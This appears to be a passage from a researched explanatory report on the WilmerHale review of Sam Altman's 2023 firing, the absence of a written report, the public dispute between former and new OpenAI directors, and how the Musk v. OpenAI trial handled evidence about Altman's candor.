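According to Farrow and Marantz's investigation in *The New Yorker*, the directors who lost their seats in November 2023 would leave only if there was an independent inquiry into the allegations against Altman. The article reports that Altman fought the idea and told two people that the mere existence of an investigation would make him look guilty, which he denies. He eventually accepted a "review" of "recent events", which was vaguer than an investigation into whether he had deceived people.

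Taylor and Summers, the two new directors, insisted on controlling the review. In a December update (OpenAI, 2023), Taylor wrote that they had interviewed several leading law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. The firm had carried out internal investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed because of accounting fraud.

Altman had some say in who would oversee the inquiry into his conduct. During the negotiations, he texted Nadella at Microsoft to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, adding "and then bret handles the investigation". That weakens the case for calling the review independent, but it does not show that Taylor treated him leniently. The two sides had only a few days to agree on someone, and D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was still on the board when the review ended.

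### What WilmerHale examined and concluded

OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale's lawyers had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and others. They examined the management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board, and others they found themselves. The McCauley claim fits that description, and at least one former director probably mentioned it. But in the summary, OpenAI did not mention Toner's paper, McCauley or any particular statement by Altman.

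WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board led to his dismissal. The lawyers ruled out concerns about safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors and customers as causes. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

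OpenAI did not explain what caused the loss of trust. The phrase "breakdown in trust" would apply whether Altman lied to the directors or they wrongly suspected him of lying.

WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November 2023, which contained the candor charge, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The lawyers therefore accepted that the directors had dismissed Altman because they thought he had not been candid. Taylor went a little further on a call with reporters, saying the review had found that the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024). These conclusions count against the theory that the directors used a complaint about honesty to cover an ideological coup. They do not settle whether the complaint was correct, since the directors could have sincerely but wrongly believed that Altman misled them.

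WilmerHale's conclusion most favourable to Altman was that his conduct "did not mandate removal", although the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing him. A careful lawyer could reach that conclusion even if Altman had knowingly told Sutskever something false about McCauley, since the board might have reprimanded him and kept him on. The lawyer could reach it more easily if Altman had merely misunderstood McCauley. The conclusion therefore doesn't show which of these happened, and it is not a finding that he told the truth.

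The new directors went further than the lawyers by expressing "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman and putting Altman back on the board. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, described them as trying to move past a tumultuous period. OpenAI announced the vote of confidence together with the lawyers' findings, but the vote was the new board's own decision about who should run the company. The directors could also consider that nearly all the staff had threatened to leave if Altman did not return.

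The new board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous hotline for employees. A hotline might have given Murati another way to raise her complaints, but it would not have helped with a chief executive's private calls to directors.

### The missing report

OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that WilmerHale's lawyers had submitted their report and that OpenAI had not published it. Two years later, people involved in the inquiry told Farrow and Marantz that nobody had written a report and that the lawyers had briefed Taylor and Summers orally. A person close to the inquiry said that this was partly on the advice of the two directors' personal attorneys. Taylor did not dispute that there was no report, and told the magazine that, given the oral briefings, there had been "no need for a formal written report".

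Private companies sometimes avoid putting such findings in writing to limit their legal liability. But OpenAI was controlled by a charity, and its dismissal of Altman had made news around the world. Farrow and Marantz compare OpenAI, which published about 800 words on the review, with Uber, whose outside investigators released a 13-page summary in 2017.

Without a report, outsiders cannot check whether the lawyers asked about the McCauley claim. It is also unclear who heard the findings. Altman told the magazine he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge of the situation called that "an absolute, outright lie". Altman had stated it as his belief, so he could have been wrong without lying.

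Six people close to the inquiry told Farrow and Marantz that it seemed designed to limit transparency. One employee said the investigators were interested only in "the narrow range of what happened during the board drama" and not in Altman's longer record. The employee thought they wanted to acquit him. Others held back because they doubted that the investigators would protect their anonymity. Some of the lawyers involved said they had followed the facts wherever they led, and Taylor called the review "thorough and independent".

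A narrow focus on the board might have helped with the McCauley claim, since the alleged conversation and the directors' comparison of notes were part of the board conflict. But Farrow and Marantz also write that the inquiry appears to have devoted much of its effort to looking for clear criminality. Telling one director something false about another's opinion is not normally a crime, so lawyers looking for crimes would have had little reason to establish exactly what Altman said.

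One person close to the inquiry said it had not found Altman to be "a George Washington cherry tree of integrity", alluding to the legend that Washington, as a boy, could not tell a lie. Although it is only a quip from an unnamed source, the remark is the closest anyone involved has come to revealing what the lawyers thought of Altman's honesty.

### The dispute in *The Economist*

On the day OpenAI published the summary, Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable, and that they had told the investigators so. On 26 May 2024 they published an article in *The Economist*, mostly about why AI needs regulation. In it they complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify its conclusion about Altman's conduct and had not released the investigation report, which they evidently assumed existed.

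Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine four days later. They rejected the two women's claims about events at OpenAI, pointed out that their first step had been to commission an outside review, and regretted that Toner "continues to revisit issues that were thoroughly examined". Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) quotes their description of Altman as "highly forthcoming".

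Taylor and Summers were speaking from experience and would have had reason to complain if Altman had misled them, so their account is evidence of how he treated the new board. But they became directors only in November 2023, when he had just been fired over his candor and then reinstated, and they were overseeing an inquiry into him. Even someone who habitually misled people would probably have been careful with them. Their experience therefore hardly bears on what he said to the previous board.

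In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Marcus accused Taylor and Summers of answering a charge about safety that the old board never made and avoiding its actual charge, which was about candor. He is right about the board's November 2023 announcement, which did not mention safety, but Taylor and Summers were also answering Toner's more recent remarks about the launch of ChatGPT. They replied that ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thought the launch was dangerous, but it doesn't explain why the directors had to learn of it from social media. Taylor and Summers also did not say what WilmerHale had concluded about the McCauley claim, although they had heard the lawyers' findings.

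### Why Musk's lawyers wanted evidence about the firing

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). His 2024 lawsuit also named OpenAI and Microsoft. In July 2025, federal magistrate judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's firing (MLex, *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing*, 2025). Hixson agreed that the documents were "relevant" to Musk's claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust (Eslinger, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*, 2025).

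The firing was useful to Musk because the nonprofit board was supposed to keep the company to its mission. If Altman had withheld information from the directors and then outlasted them after they dismissed him, Musk could argue that the charity no longer controlled the business. Altman was also a central witness on the founders' early plans, so evidence that he had misled his own board gave jurors a reason to doubt him. Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) also reports testimony that Musk had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development.

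In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that there was enough evidence for the case to go to a jury. She did not decide which side was right. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the ruling confirmed there was "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given Musk false assurances, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Those assurances were given to Musk, not to OpenAI's directors.

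### What the jury was not allowed to hear

Each side asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude evidence that might help the other. She ruled on these requests on 25 March 2026 in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Two of her rulings affected the evidence on the McCauley claim.

Musk objected to evidence about WilmerHale. Gonzalez Rogers allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She wrote that letting OpenAI describe the investigation would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". Her ruling meant that the jury could not endorse or reject the firm's conclusions, but it was not a criticism of WilmerHale's work.

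Musk's lawyers attached five exhibits to their request: board resolutions, a press release, two sets of e-mails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. None of them was a report by WilmerHale. The absence of a report fits *The New Yorker*'s account, although OpenAI could also have withheld a written report as confidential legal advice.

OpenAI objected to a *Wall Street Journal* article of 28 March 2025 about Altman's removal and return, evidently Hagey's excerpt, which a lawyer had asked McCauley about in her deposition. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the article was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Its author was not going to testify. She also excluded the parts of the depositions that quoted or responded to the article, so that Musk could not bring it in through "a backdoor". She allowed questions about the *Economist* article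 because Toner and McCauley had written it.

The ruling on the *Journal* article may have kept the best evidence on the McCauley claim out of the trial. McCauley answered "Yes" under oath to a lawyer's question. If the lawyer took that question from the excerpt, the jury probably never heard her answer. This is an inference, because Gonzalez Rogers identified the disputed passages only by page and line, but it would explain why the answer is missing from reports of the trial. The ruling also makes it more likely that the lawyer's wording came from Hagey.

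Musk's lawyers could also have put the claim before the jury through testimony from anyone who heard Altman make it, because under the federal rules of evidence a party's own statement is not hearsay when his opponent uses it against him. If Hagey is right, the person who heard it was Sutskever, who testified in court on 11 May. No published report describes either side asking him about it.

### The witnesses and what they stood to gain

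Jurors heard from two former directors about the firing on 7 May, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*. Most of the people who testified about Altman's honesty had a personal or financial interest of some kind:

| Witness | How the jury heard the testimony | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Toner | Recorded deposition | Voted to fire Altman, who had tried to remove her |
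| McCauley | Recorded deposition | Voted to fire Altman |
| Sutskever | In court | Voted to fire Altman; has a stake in OpenAI that he put at about $7 billion |
| Murati | Recorded deposition | Supplied material for the Sutskever memo; now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab |
| Altman | In court | Defendant, whom Musk wanted removed from OpenAI's leadership |
| Taylor | In court | Chairs the board that reinstated Altman as a director |

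ABC7 News reported that Sutskever had a stake in OpenAI. This makes his criticism of Altman more credible, since he stood to lose money if that criticism damaged the company. It also makes the testimony that helped OpenAI less credible, such as his remark that its mission "is larger than the structure".

Taylor had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman told directors in October 2023, because he joined the board only after the firing. He had overseen the WilmerHale review, but Gonzalez Rogers's order barred him from telling jurors that a law firm had independently investigated the dismissal. In the testimony DW reported, Taylor discussed a takeover offer for OpenAI from a consortium led by xAI, Musk's AI company. That testimony supported OpenAI's argument about Musk's motives but was unrelated to Altman's candor. Taylor's published view on that subject is still the one he and Summers gave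 in *The Economist*.

OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government, and Gonzalez Rogers considered Musk's involvement in xAI "highly relevant". Musk's motives cannot change what McCauley knew about her own opinion, but they may have affected which questions his lawyers asked. The lawyers wanted to show that Altman was generally dishonest, which did not require reconstructing one conversation about Toner's seat. OpenAI also had a reason to protect Altman's reputation, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

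### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, WMOT (2026) reports. The limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). Since Musk sued in 2024, the case depended on what he knew, or should have known, by 2021. He maintained that he concluded only in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture. Altman's alleged statement about McCauley came about two years after the 2021 cut-off, so it could not have affected the jury's decision.

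The verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. They did not decide whether Altman and OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust, or whether Microsoft had helped them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims orally, with a written ruling to follow. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and that she had been prepared to "dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

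Altman therefore won without any ruling on whether he had been honest with Musk or with his directors. Even a verdict on Musk's accusations might not have settled the directors' charge, because misleading a board and betraying a donor are separate accusations. Jurors could have believed everything Toner said and still found that OpenAI had broken no obligation to Musk.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Appeals courts normally work from the trial record and do not question witnesses, so an appeal would not itself establish what Altman had said about McCauley. If the judges revived the case and it went to a second trial, lawyers would have another chance to ask Altman and Sutskever about it under oath.
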